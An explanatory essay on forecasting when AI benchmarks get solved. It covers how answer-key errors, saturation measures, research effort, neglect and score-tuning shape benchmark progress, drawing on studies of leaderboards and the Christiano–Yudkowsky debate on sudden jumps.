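# How research interest affects when AI benchmarks are solved, and how to forecast it

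## Difficulty, interest and what counts as solving a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed task or set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track progress. A benchmark can be a few hundred maths problems, a multiple-choice exam, or a video game that a program has to play better than a person does. The state of the art at any date is the best score reported by then, and a result that improves it is a record. The records form a rising line when plotted against time, and people who want to know when AI will solve a benchmark usually start by looking at that line.

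When a benchmark is solved depends on both its difficulty and the interest in it. Difficulty is the skill, method and computing power a system needs to reach a given score. Interest is the effort people put into the benchmark, in teams, researcher time, money, computing power and evaluation runs. The record of best scores alone cannot separate the two. Suppose the best score on a test has stood at 60% for three years. The test may be beyond present methods, and a dozen good teams may have failed at it. Or two teams may have tried it in the year it came out, published their papers and moved on, and nobody has run a newer system on it since. The record is the same in both cases, but the forecasts should be very different, because the first benchmark needs a better method and the second may only need a month of someone's work.

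### How high a score can go

To judge whether scores on a benchmark have stalled, one has to know how much room for improvement was left. Most scales end at 100%, but a test with mistakes in its answer key has a lower practical ceiling, because a system can lose points for correct answers. The best-documented case is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects released in 2020. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts re-checked 100 questions from each subject, and the paper estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some questions had no right option or two right options, some referred to a missing equation, and others had the wrong answer in the key. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors.

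GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the highest honest score at about 93%, so the models had little left to gain when reporting stopped, although they were still almost ten points short of 100%.

The 93% is approximate because a system that guesses on a question with two defensible answers will sometimes match the key, and a system that saw the test during training can repeat the key's mistakes. Gema and colleagues found that in some subjects, including formal logic, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, and they suspected memorisation. Errors also change how models rank. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th to first in virology when only the sound questions were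 counted. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a similar problem in ten standard test sets, where larger models were better at reproducing the wrong labels and worse at finding the right ones.

Test makers can badly underestimate how many of their problems contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of research-level maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the makers knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The makers corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. If each of those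 errors would have denied a correct solver the point, a perfect system would have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4, and the benchmark would have looked hard.

### Three meanings of "solved"

The oldest meaning of solving a benchmark is that AI matches people, so the result depends on which people are chosen. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that about five years ago OpenAI gave its test of grade-school maths problems to a group of children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60%, and to an early model, which scored 55%. OpenAI's researchers also thought that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. The model had therefore almost matched the children but was little more than halfway to the level expected of a bright middle-school student. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline: a demographically representative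 sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Game milestones tend to use other comparisons. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the question list of the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, they range from a human novice at a randomly chosen computer game to the best StarCraft 2 players in the world.

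"Saturated" can also mean that scores have come close to the ceiling. OpenAI used the word this way in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement that its new model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 with a score of 98%.

In the remaining sense, a benchmark is solved when its scores no longer distinguish between the best systems. No single score can establish this, because it depends on how a whole group of systems performs. A benchmark can still rank systems when scores are fairly near its ceiling. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported 88% for Anthropic's model on the corrected Tier 4 and about 75% for OpenAI's. With 41 private problems, that gap is about five problems, or roughly one and a half standard errors if one treats the two scores as independent samples, so the ranking was suggestive at best.

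Some tests become imprecise even when scores don't bunch together. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human programmer. Once a model solves the longest tasks in the set, the estimate has no upper bound. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

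### The saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the loss of separation between top systems. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems are statistically alike and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. When the top systems are alike but their scores are not approaching the ceiling, it uses the term stagnation. For forecasting, it helps to use "stagnation" a little more broadly, for any best score that has stayed flat below the ceiling, whatever the cause.

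The index starts from the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. The number of test items is n, and the formula uses its square root as an "effective size". (Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the raw count the huge ones would seem to have almost no noise.) The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ].

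The index is exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE is the gap divided by this error. It is near 1 when the gap is small relative to the error and near 0 when the gap is large.

For a benchmark with 400 items, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 88%, the effective size is 20. The variances of the two scores are 0.92 × 0.08 / 20 = 0.0037 and 0.88 × 0.12 / 20 = 0.0053, so the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.0037 + 0.0053) = 0.095. The gap of 0.04 is 0.42 standard errors, which gives a saturation of exp(−0.42²) = 0.84. On the paper's scale, 0.7 to 0.9 is high saturation and 0.9 or above is very high.

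The index depends heavily on the number of items, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of that number. With all 400 items in the formula, the standard error drops to 0.021, the ratio rises to 1.89 and the index falls to 0.03, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this change on their own benchmarks, the ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The index is therefore reasonably good for ranking benchmarks but unreliable for classifying any one of them.

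The index can also be high when scores are low, because the formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling instead of 100%. MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, has top-five scores between 98.2% and 99.2% and an index of 0.92. A 400-item test on which the best system scored 30% and the fifth-best 26% would also have an index of 0.92. (Sampling noise is greatest for scores around 50%, so a four-point gap is weaker evidence of a real difference at 30% than at 90%.) Akhtar and colleagues warn against treating such a cluster of scores as a sign that the task is solved, and expect that new methods can spread the systems out again. Something like this happened on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% on 48 problems, which was one problem ahead of the next model and not a statistically significant lead. Those models were from 2025, and the scores of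 75% and 88% followed in 2026.

### Why a curve goes flat

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, name three causes of a long period without a new record on a benchmark: technology may have stalled, researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or systems may have reached its inherent ceiling. In all three cases, the record climbs early and then plateaus.

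By contrast, Akhtar and colleagues list model limits, noisy evaluation, an insensitive test and flaws in the test itself as explanations for stagnation. They do not list neglect, although they caution elsewhere that many leaderboards are not updated and omit new models. This omission matters because both groups treat the best result so far as the top of the scale. Ott and colleagues measure each new record as a share of the distance between the first result and the last, so every benchmark ends at 100% of its own range, including one that researchers dropped after the third paper. They had little choice, since most benchmarks lack carefully established floors and ceilings. But this kind of method cannot show that researchers could easily have achieved a better score.

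The same ambiguity affects a more theoretical argument. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a reliability ceiling for any task in which a model must produce an output. The ceiling is I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. For arithmetic the ratio is 1. For creative writing it is lower, because the right output also depends on the reader's taste, and a larger model cannot make up for information missing from the prompt. As evidence, Majumdar notes that most writing benchmarks, along with the question-answering sets Natural Questions and QuAC, have a high saturation index and top scores well short of the maximum. This may well be a true ceiling. But QuAC dates from 2018 and Natural Questions from 2019, and if laboratories have stopped running their newest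 models on them, the scores would bunch up below the maximum even without a ceiling.

Some evidence can distinguish the causes of a plateau. An audit of the test items shows whether scores are near the ceiling. Results below the record help separate difficulty from neglect. Many failed attempts during a plateau suggest that the benchmark is hard. An absence of attempts suggests neglect, but teams often don't publish their failures, so there may have been attempts that went unrecorded. Many benchmarks have too few results for this comparison, as only about half of those that Ott and colleagues collected have results from three or more dates. A sudden jump after a long plateau proves that the ceiling was higher than the plateau. Finding out whether a new method or a new team caused the jump requires checking who achieved it and how.

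### Feasible and achieved

The 2016 survey asked AI researchers when each of a list of tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could carry it out in less than a year if it chose to. The instructions added, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." The list included playing new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players and outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games. By contrast, a task is achieved only when somebody has done it and reported it.

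An achievement can therefore come up to a year after it becomes feasible even if a laboratory starts at once, and any length of time after if none starts. This delay also makes feasibility forecasts easier to confirm than to refute. A researcher who answered "three years" for Angry Birds is proved right if a program wins by then, but if none does, the researcher can reply that no rich laboratory tried.

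In 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same fixed distance apart. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a commentary in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, reports that a mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. The commentary criticizes OpenAI for not running a control. Unless older models are given the same search over the same problems, a new result may show only that someone finally looked. The criticism is fair, but anyone who reproduced the result afterwards had a large hint, because they already knew the conjecture was false.

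*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with the same budget of $300 per problem for each system. Answers had to be formal proofs or disproofs that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The equal budgets make the systems comparable, but the scores are weaker evidence of what AI can feasibly solve, since a laboratory that cared about one of these problems could spend a thousand times as much on it.

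### Measuring interest

A forecaster would most like to count serious attempts, meaning sustained efforts by teams with current methods and enough computing power to have a real chance of success. No public register of these attempts exists, so people use proxies.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Teams that submit to a contest or leaderboard | How hard each team tried; teams that gave up before submitting |
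| Papers | Published results on the benchmark | Unpublished company work and most failures |
| Citations | Mentions of the paper that introduced the benchmark | Whether the citing authors ever ran it; the total never falls, even after everyone has left |
| Prize money | What a sponsor will pay for a solution | Whether anyone good responded; large companies may not need the money |
| Computing power | The cost of training and running the systems | Companies seldom publish it, and little of it may be for the benchmark in question |
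| Mentions in model releases | Tests that companies choose to show | Tests that they run and leave out |
| Whether anyone has run the newest models | How up to date the record is | Any effort beyond one routine run |

Computing power has become an awkward measure of interest because developers now train general-purpose models for many tasks at once. Such a model can solve a benchmark that nobody trained it for, so interest in that benchmark may consist of one person spending an afternoon on an evaluation. This makes the last measure in the table more informative than it looks. Akhtar and colleagues recorded it for each of their 60 benchmarks, as a yes or no for the leading models of 2025, along with citations and the number of technical reports that mention the benchmark.

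A missing score in a model release is also hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU or MATH-500. Saturation is the likely reason, since strong models had already scored near the maximum on both. But the same paper cautions that a company may also drop a benchmark because of cost, strategy or public image, and outsiders can't tell from the missing score which reason applies.

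## How more effort could bring a solution forward

Extra effort can bring a solution forward because more teams make more attempts, research accumulates faster, someone finally applies existing methods, or teams tune their systems to the test itself. These mechanisms have different limits and produce different patterns in the scores.

### More attempts

The simplest model treats every serious attempt as a separate chance of success. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

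1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2%, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 9.6% for 5 teams and 64% for 50 teams. If every team makes one attempt a year, the cumulative chance of success passes 50% in the seventh year with 5 teams and in the first year with 50. Returns diminish even here, since another 50 teams would raise the one-year chance only from 64% to 87%.

The assumption that attempts are independent is weak, because teams working on the same benchmark read the same papers and often start from the same models, so they tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard approach can solve the benchmark, and that if it can, each team using it has a 20% chance of success. Each team's overall chance is still 2%. But the chance that at least one team succeeds is 6.7% with 5 teams and only 10% with 50, because every team fails if the approach cannot work.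 The 50 teams are about as likely to solve the benchmark as 5 independent teams with a 2% chance each.

Correlation also changes how much a forecaster can learn from failures. If the attempts are independent and p is known, five failures don't change the sixth attempt's chance of success. In the correlated example, five failures cut the chance that the approach can work from 10% to 3.5%, and the sixth team's chance of success from 2% to 0.7%. The model also assumes that all teams are equally good, so a contest that doubles its entrants by attracting beginners gains much less than the formula implies.

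If this mechanism matters, benchmarks with more serious attempts should be solved sooner, especially when the teams use different methods. The winning system does not have to build on the previous record, and it may come from a team that had attracted little attention.

### Faster accumulation of knowledge

Attempts also teach people things, and growth economists have a standard formula for this, the knowledge production function:

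dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^φ.

A is the stock of knowledge, R is the number of researchers and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes crowding. It is below one when researchers repeat each other's work or compete for the same grants, and it could be above one if they gain enough from specialising. The exponent φ describes spillovers from earlier work. It is positive when existing results, code and data make the next advance easier, and negative when earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas.

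With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by √2, a gain of 41%. A benchmark that is four years away at the present pace would then be about 2.8 years away, leaving aside any change in φ's effect along the way. Doubling the speed would take four times as many people. (Tamay Besiroglu has made estimates of this kind for machine learning.)

The formula is much less believable for sudden surges. It implies that 10,000 times as many researchers would work 100 times as fast and finish the four-year problem in about two weeks. In a conversation that Epoch AI published, one speaker objects that engineers trying to speed up an assembly line can make only so much progress in five minutes, however many of them there are. Benchmark work has the same limit, because a training run takes time and the next experiment often depends on its result.

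The best-known evidence on spillovers comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort rose substantially across industries, products and firms while its productivity fell sharply. Effort here is the "effective number of researchers", or research spending divided by a scientist's wage, and productivity is the percentage growth that this effort produces. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

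That choice of measure is disputed. Clancy's review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, uses US corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That increase is 1.5% of a 100-bushel yield but only 1.0% of a 150-bushel yield, so research became less productive in percentage terms but stayed just as productive in bushels. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks of the percentage measure, "why should that be the benchmark?"

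AI benchmarks have the same ambiguity, and it can change a forecast by years. Suppose a team working at constant effort raises the best score from 60% to 70% in a year. If the same effort adds the same number of points each year, the score reaches 90% two years later. But the error rate also fell by a quarter that year, from 40% to 30%. If the same effort cuts errors by the same percentage each year, going from 70% to 90% takes about four years.

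Researchers also disagree about the cause of the decline. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts the data but points out that Bloom and colleagues' model has three adjustable parameters: the returns to adding researchers, the returns to ideas in the wider economy, and the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Infinitely many combinations fit the data, and the 2020 paper holds the first two parameters fixed and attributes the whole decline to the third. Clancy also lists institutional explanations, such as companies' retreat from basic science and the ageing of the scientific workforce.

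For a benchmark, the distinction matters most when researchers leave. If crowding is the problem and λ is 0.5, losing half the researchers slows progress by only 29%, and each remaining researcher gets more done. If the easy ideas are gone and there is no crowding, losing half the researchers slows progress by half.

Clancy reports an objection from Guzey and Rischel, who argue that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, so diminishing returns within each old kind hardly matter. Health data from Bloom and colleagues are partial evidence against this, since each extra year of life took more and more research even as medicine moved through several new kinds of treatment. But the objection is stronger for a single benchmark than for a whole economy, because one new method can make years of refinements to the old one irrelevant.

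If progress depends mainly on accumulated knowledge, the record score should rise in many small steps, with different teams building on each other's published work. Adding researchers should speed up progress less than proportionally and after a delay. The effect also depends on teams sharing their methods, because a company that keeps its methods secret adds only to its own knowledge.

### Neglect and sudden jumps

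A feasible benchmark can stay unsolved until a team chooses to do the work. Suppose a benchmark becomes feasible in 2023, the work takes a year, and nobody starts until 2026, so it is solved in 2027. A team starting in 2024 would have solved it in 2025, two years earlier. A team starting in 2020 would have solved it in 2024, only three years earlier, because it would have had to wait until 2023 for the method.

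The delay between the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables is an example from before AI. The first worked for about a month in 1858, and the second came eight years later. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes most of the delay to a lack of support and suggests that one persistent fundraiser, Cyrus West Field, may have changed the date by years. It also discusses the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War that fired shells about 25 miles into the air and may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

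When someone finally does try, the record can jump. A convenient way to measure the jump is in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new score − old score) / r − t,

where r is the past rate of improvement per year and t is the number of years since the old record. The methods page of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) has an example in which a record rises from 600 to 800 units in five years after a trend of two units a year. That is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

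Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that jumps of this sort happen mostly in neglected fields. In a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about whether AI will change the world gradually or abruptly (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he expected things to be easier to improve when people have spent little money on them. Where many well-funded teams compete, they have already made the easy gains, and progress continues in small steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales could rise from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because its chief executive had ignored an obvious improvement for years.

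Christiano's main example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He uses the phrase "pulling an AlphaGo" for cases where a large laboratory takes over a record that a single programmer used to hold. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he says that Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year from 1980 to 2015. The first published AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend.

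The larger jump came with DeepMind's later system, which the discussion calls AlphaZero. Christiano puts it about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, where rating differences correspond to chances of winning. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the system was 11 years ahead of the trend. He lowers this to roughly ten years to account for faster hardware and because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength. Yet he thinks DeepMind beat the best humans only slightly ahead of schedule, so the large laboratory's arrival moved the date of that milestone much less than the ten-year figure suggests.

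Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight to make the trend look smooth, and he thought that going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that stones were just a label for a fixed Elo difference and that the trend graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the point about units. The estimate of the earlier trend is still fairly rough, because the records for Go are less detailed than those for chess.

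Yudkowsky's wider objection is that progress can jump even on problems that haven't been neglected. In his view, AlphaGo added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend. He also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which shocked specialists who had already seen its predecessor. He attributes its success to DeepMind's rare ability to combine many known pieces into one complicated system. Christiano answered that he didn't know how many people had been working on the problem, so it remained unclear whether it had been neglected. Yudkowsky also doubts that competition reliably removes easy gains, even in financial markets. Prices seemed to him to react late to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had been reading about for weeks.

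The hardest problem for Christiano's argument is deciding what counts as a field. Yudkowsky suggests that an industry with trillions of dollars in it may still have a neglected area. Computer Go was neglected in 2014 if the field is people writing Go programs, but less so if it includes everyone working on neural networks. Unless forecasters define the field beforehand, they can attribute any jump to neglect afterwards.

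Data on other technologies give the argument some support. AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends and counted jumps of more than ten years of progress. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. People seldom make a ship large for its own sake, so this roughly fits the idea that jumps occur in quantities nobody is directly trying to maximise.

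But the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, and the count depends on how they extended each trend. Two measures of British warship size had a total of 17 jumps under the usual assumptions, but none if growth followed a steeper, hyperbolic curve. Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as an open question.

Comparing chess and Go gives more direct evidence. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs on a Swedish list never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and Christiano notes that Go had received much less development effort than chess. But this is only one pair of games, and ten years is a coarse threshold for AI. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, also falls below it, although the contest trend before it covered only two years.

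Jumps can also have nothing to do with effort. Aeroplanes became steadily faster after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When they managed it in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. Scores on a benchmark that gives points only for a complete solution can likewise stay at zero while systems get better at each step of the task.

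If neglect explains a sudden jump in benchmark scores, few teams should have made serious attempts during the long flat period before it. The jump should come from the first well-resourced team to try, using methods that already worked elsewhere, and progress should become smoother as others join. The first capable team should therefore matter far more than the tenth. Large jumps on benchmarks where many strong teams were already competing would be evidence against Christiano's view and for Yudkowsky's.

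### Tuning to the test

Effort can also raise a score without a matching rise in skill. The mildest form is trying many versions and reporting the best. If a system's true accuracy is s and the test has N items, the expected best score from n independent runs is about

s + cₙ · √[ s(1 − s)/N ],

where cₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.16 for 5 draws and 2.25 for 50. On a 400-item test, a system with a true accuracy of 70% would reach about 72.7% as the best of 5 runs and 75.2% as the best of 50. The extra 2.5 points come from luck alone.

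Assuming that runs are independent overstates this effect, because versions of one system get many of the same questions wrong. Other kinds of tuning can do more. A team can train on questions that closely resemble the test, or a model can memorise the answers, as Gema and colleagues suspected of some models on MMLU. A game-playing program can memorise a fixed set of levels, though the Angry Birds question in the 2016 expert survey rules this out by specifying new levels. Teams can also sacrifice qualities that the score doesn't measure. For example, the Paris Gun's shells went higher than any before them, but they carried a small payload, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city.

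If teams tune to the benchmark, they should score higher on it than on fresh items of the same difficulty, and the gap should widen as they make more submissions. Tuning brings forward the date when a score on the public leaderboard passes 90%, but that score may mislead a forecaster who is trying to predict when AI will have the skill.

### When interest should matter little

More interest does little for a benchmark when no known method can solve it. If each team's chance is 0.01%, 50 teams together have only a 0.5% chance. Funding a search for new methods may still help, but that search can take much longer than a contest or grant lasts.

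Progress can speed up suddenly once a new method appears. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance at low temperatures, and theory seemed to rule them out above about 30 kelvin. After researchers found a new family of ceramic superconductors in 1986, the record reached about 125 kelvin within two years. Similarly, a benchmark that needs a new method should have a long plateau with many failed attempts, and then several teams should solve it soon after one publishes the method.

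Interest in a particular benchmark should also matter little when progress comes from general research elsewhere. Suppose 10 people work on the benchmark and 10,000 work on general methods that would solve it equally well. Doubling the 10 raises the total by 0.1%, which with λ = 0.5 speeds up progress by about 0.05%. This assumes that general work counts fully towards the benchmark, which may not hold if the last steps need an interface or training data that only specialists would bother to make. Where it does hold, popular and obscure benchmarks that need similar skills should be solved at about the same time, soon after a stronger general-purpose model comes out, provided that someone runs the model on them.

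## What leaderboard and publication records show

If research effort brings solutions forward, AI systems should have solved popular benchmarks sooner than neglected ones of similar difficulty. Five studies of past results are relevant. None of them assigned effort to benchmarks at random, so the researchers had to infer its effect from scores, citations and author lists produced for other purposes.

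Three of the five studies used data from Papers with Code, a website that gathered benchmark results from published papers and was the largest collection of its kind. Their findings are not fully independent, because any result missing from the site is missing from all three.

### Most benchmarks attract few results

The widest survey is by Ott and colleagues, who named stalled technology, lost interest and a true ceiling as the causes of a flat curve. It covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing, with results from 2008 to mid-2021. For 1,830 of the benchmarks (49%), it had results from fewer than three dates.

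The analysis of how scores develop included only benchmarks with at least five records spread over at least a year, which left 654, or 17% of the total. Some of these use several scoring rules, so there were 1,079 curves, which a clustering algorithm sorted by shape. In 460 curves (43%), the score climbed fairly steadily. In 378 (35%), it came close to its final level early and then barely moved, and in 241 (22%), it stayed flat for a long time before rising sharply.

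These percentages describe only benchmarks that people kept working on, so they aren't reliable base rates for benchmarks in general. Across the whole collection, the most common outcome was that hardly anyone reported a result, and nobody knows how many of those benchmarks were easy.

Neglect followed by a jump would appear among the 241 late risers. Ott and colleagues suggest that these curves may indicate a late breakthrough, but they did not count the teams that tried and failed during the flat years, so neglect could explain the curves equally well.

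Gaps in the data can produce the same shape. Suppose the record on a benchmark rises by two points every six months, and the database misses four records in a row. The curve will show a plateau of two and a half years followed by a jump of ten points, although progress never slowed.

Gaps of this kind were probably common. Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them, and read 365 of the citing papers. Fourteen reported a score that was a record at the time. That rate implies about 291 record-setting papers among the 7,595, while Papers with Code listed 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, sampling error alone means the true coverage could be anywhere from about 20% to 54%. An earlier analysis by Koch and colleagues had called the site's coverage good, because the papers it left out mostly had little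 impact. Both findings can be right, since a paper may set a record on an obscure benchmark and get few citations.

Attention was also uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Ott and colleagues compared 20 of these popular datasets with 20 of the others. The median popular dataset appeared in 14 papers, compared with two for the median unpopular one. Of the popular datasets, 35% had a dedicated leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20%.

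Some of the variation in interest seems to come from sources other than difficulty, because a leaderboard or a famous author doesn't make a task any easier. A forecaster needs this variation to separate the effect of interest from that of difficulty, though the separation isn't clean, since famous laboratories may also build better benchmarks. Datasets launched through a competition were no more popular than others, but this result shows very little because it compared only two datasets with three.

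Koch and colleagues (2021) asked whether this concentration was growing. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they took about 4,000 of the most cited datasets on Papers with Code and about 40,000 papers that cited them, and sorted the papers into 137 research communities, each working on one task. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is near 0 when papers spread evenly over the available datasets and near 1 when almost all papers use the same few.

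Between 2015 and 2020, these communities concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. Many also borrowed datasets built for other tasks, and researchers across the field favoured datasets from a few elite institutions. Language processing was an exception, as researchers there made more new datasets for specific tasks. In most of the field, then, a new benchmark from an unknown group was increasingly likely to be ignored. However, some of the papers may have used a dataset only for training.

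In the data of Ott and colleagues, large gains in language processing clustered around 2018 and 2019 across many tasks. They suggest that language systems improved in general while the benchmarks still had room for progress. Separate surges of interest in dozens of tasks could hardly have produced this timing, so it supports the view that benchmarks with similar demands are solved at around the same time once a better general method arrives.

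### Who sets the records

Some groups set records much more often than others, which a count of teams doesn't reflect. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers with Code. They linked the results to the papers behind them and grouped researchers into communities using more than shared authorship. The communities most likely to improve the state of the art persisted over time, spanned several institutions, and mixed different kinds of organisation.

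The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a summary from the research centre that co-published the study, adds that the typical mixture was universities and companies. It also reports that a community was more likely to beat existing results if it included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook.

Persistence alone may explain much of this. Suppose a benchmark has 80 entries, all equally likely to be the best, and one community submitted 20 of them while 60 others submitted one each. The persistent community has a 25% chance of holding the record, and each of the others has 1.25%. Large companies can also afford more computing power, and they may choose benchmarks that already look close to being solved. Whichever explanation is right, the arrival of such a group is a useful signal for a forecaster. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn, though, that their results do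 not extend beyond the popular benchmarks they chose.

They also describe a new record as a "watershed" for many members of a community. After a record, some teams may copy the winning method and push the score higher, while others conclude that the race is over and leave. If teams are copying the method, a new record is a reason to expect another one soon. But a flat curve after the record may reflect teams leaving, so the forecaster should check whether anyone is still submitting.

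The size of a record improvement depends partly on how far researchers choose to push their system. The forum post *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. It was a major advance, but the paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate on an image benchmark only from 4.94% to 4.82%. The post suggests that the researchers tuned their system until it beat the record and then stopped. If this is common, leaderboards understate what a new method can do, and progress looks smoother than it is. The same caution applies to statistical models of record sizes, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*.

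### What an extra researcher adds

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 study comes closest to measuring the return on research effort. Besiroglu combined scores on 93 benchmarks with researcher counts from publications to estimate a knowledge production function, in which progress depends on the number of researchers and the stock of existing knowledge. Research productivity was falling by 4% to 26% a year, mostly because of crowding.

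If crowding is the main cause, each extra person speeds up progress less on a busy benchmark than on a quiet one. With a crowding exponent of 0.5, as before, doubling the speed of progress takes three extra people on a benchmark with one researcher and 300 on a benchmark with 100.

Two problems weaken this conclusion. First, publication counts miss most unpublished work inside companies. If that work grew faster than published work, the number of researchers rose faster than the counts, and productivity fell even more steeply than estimated. Second, researchers may flock to a benchmark after its first big gains, when the easy improvements are already gone. The data would then show more researchers and slower progress, which looks like crowding even if the researchers didn't slow each other down.

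### Sixty language-model benchmarks

The best evidence against a large role for interest comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who tested whether older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster. They computed a saturation index for 60 text-only benchmarks, which is high when the top five scores are too close to tell apart. Twenty-nine scored 0.7 or more. In the raw data, benchmarks with more citations tended to have a higher index.

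The link with citations was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the benchmark's age. Two other measures of popularity, citation growth rate and the number of appearances in companies' technical reports, also showed no significant link.

| Measure of popularity | Correlation with saturation (ρ) | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, controlling for age | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.47 |
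| Growth rate of citations | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.15 to 0.39 |
| Appearances in technical reports | 0.05 | 0.73 | −0.23 to 0.32 |

The intervals in the last column are based on a sample size of about 50, which fits the study's correlations and p-values. The true correlation with citations could be zero, or it could be substantial, at nearly 0.5. A test on a sample this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of almost 0.4, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. The result for technical reports is better evidence of a weak link, because its estimate is close to zero and its upper limit is about 0.3.

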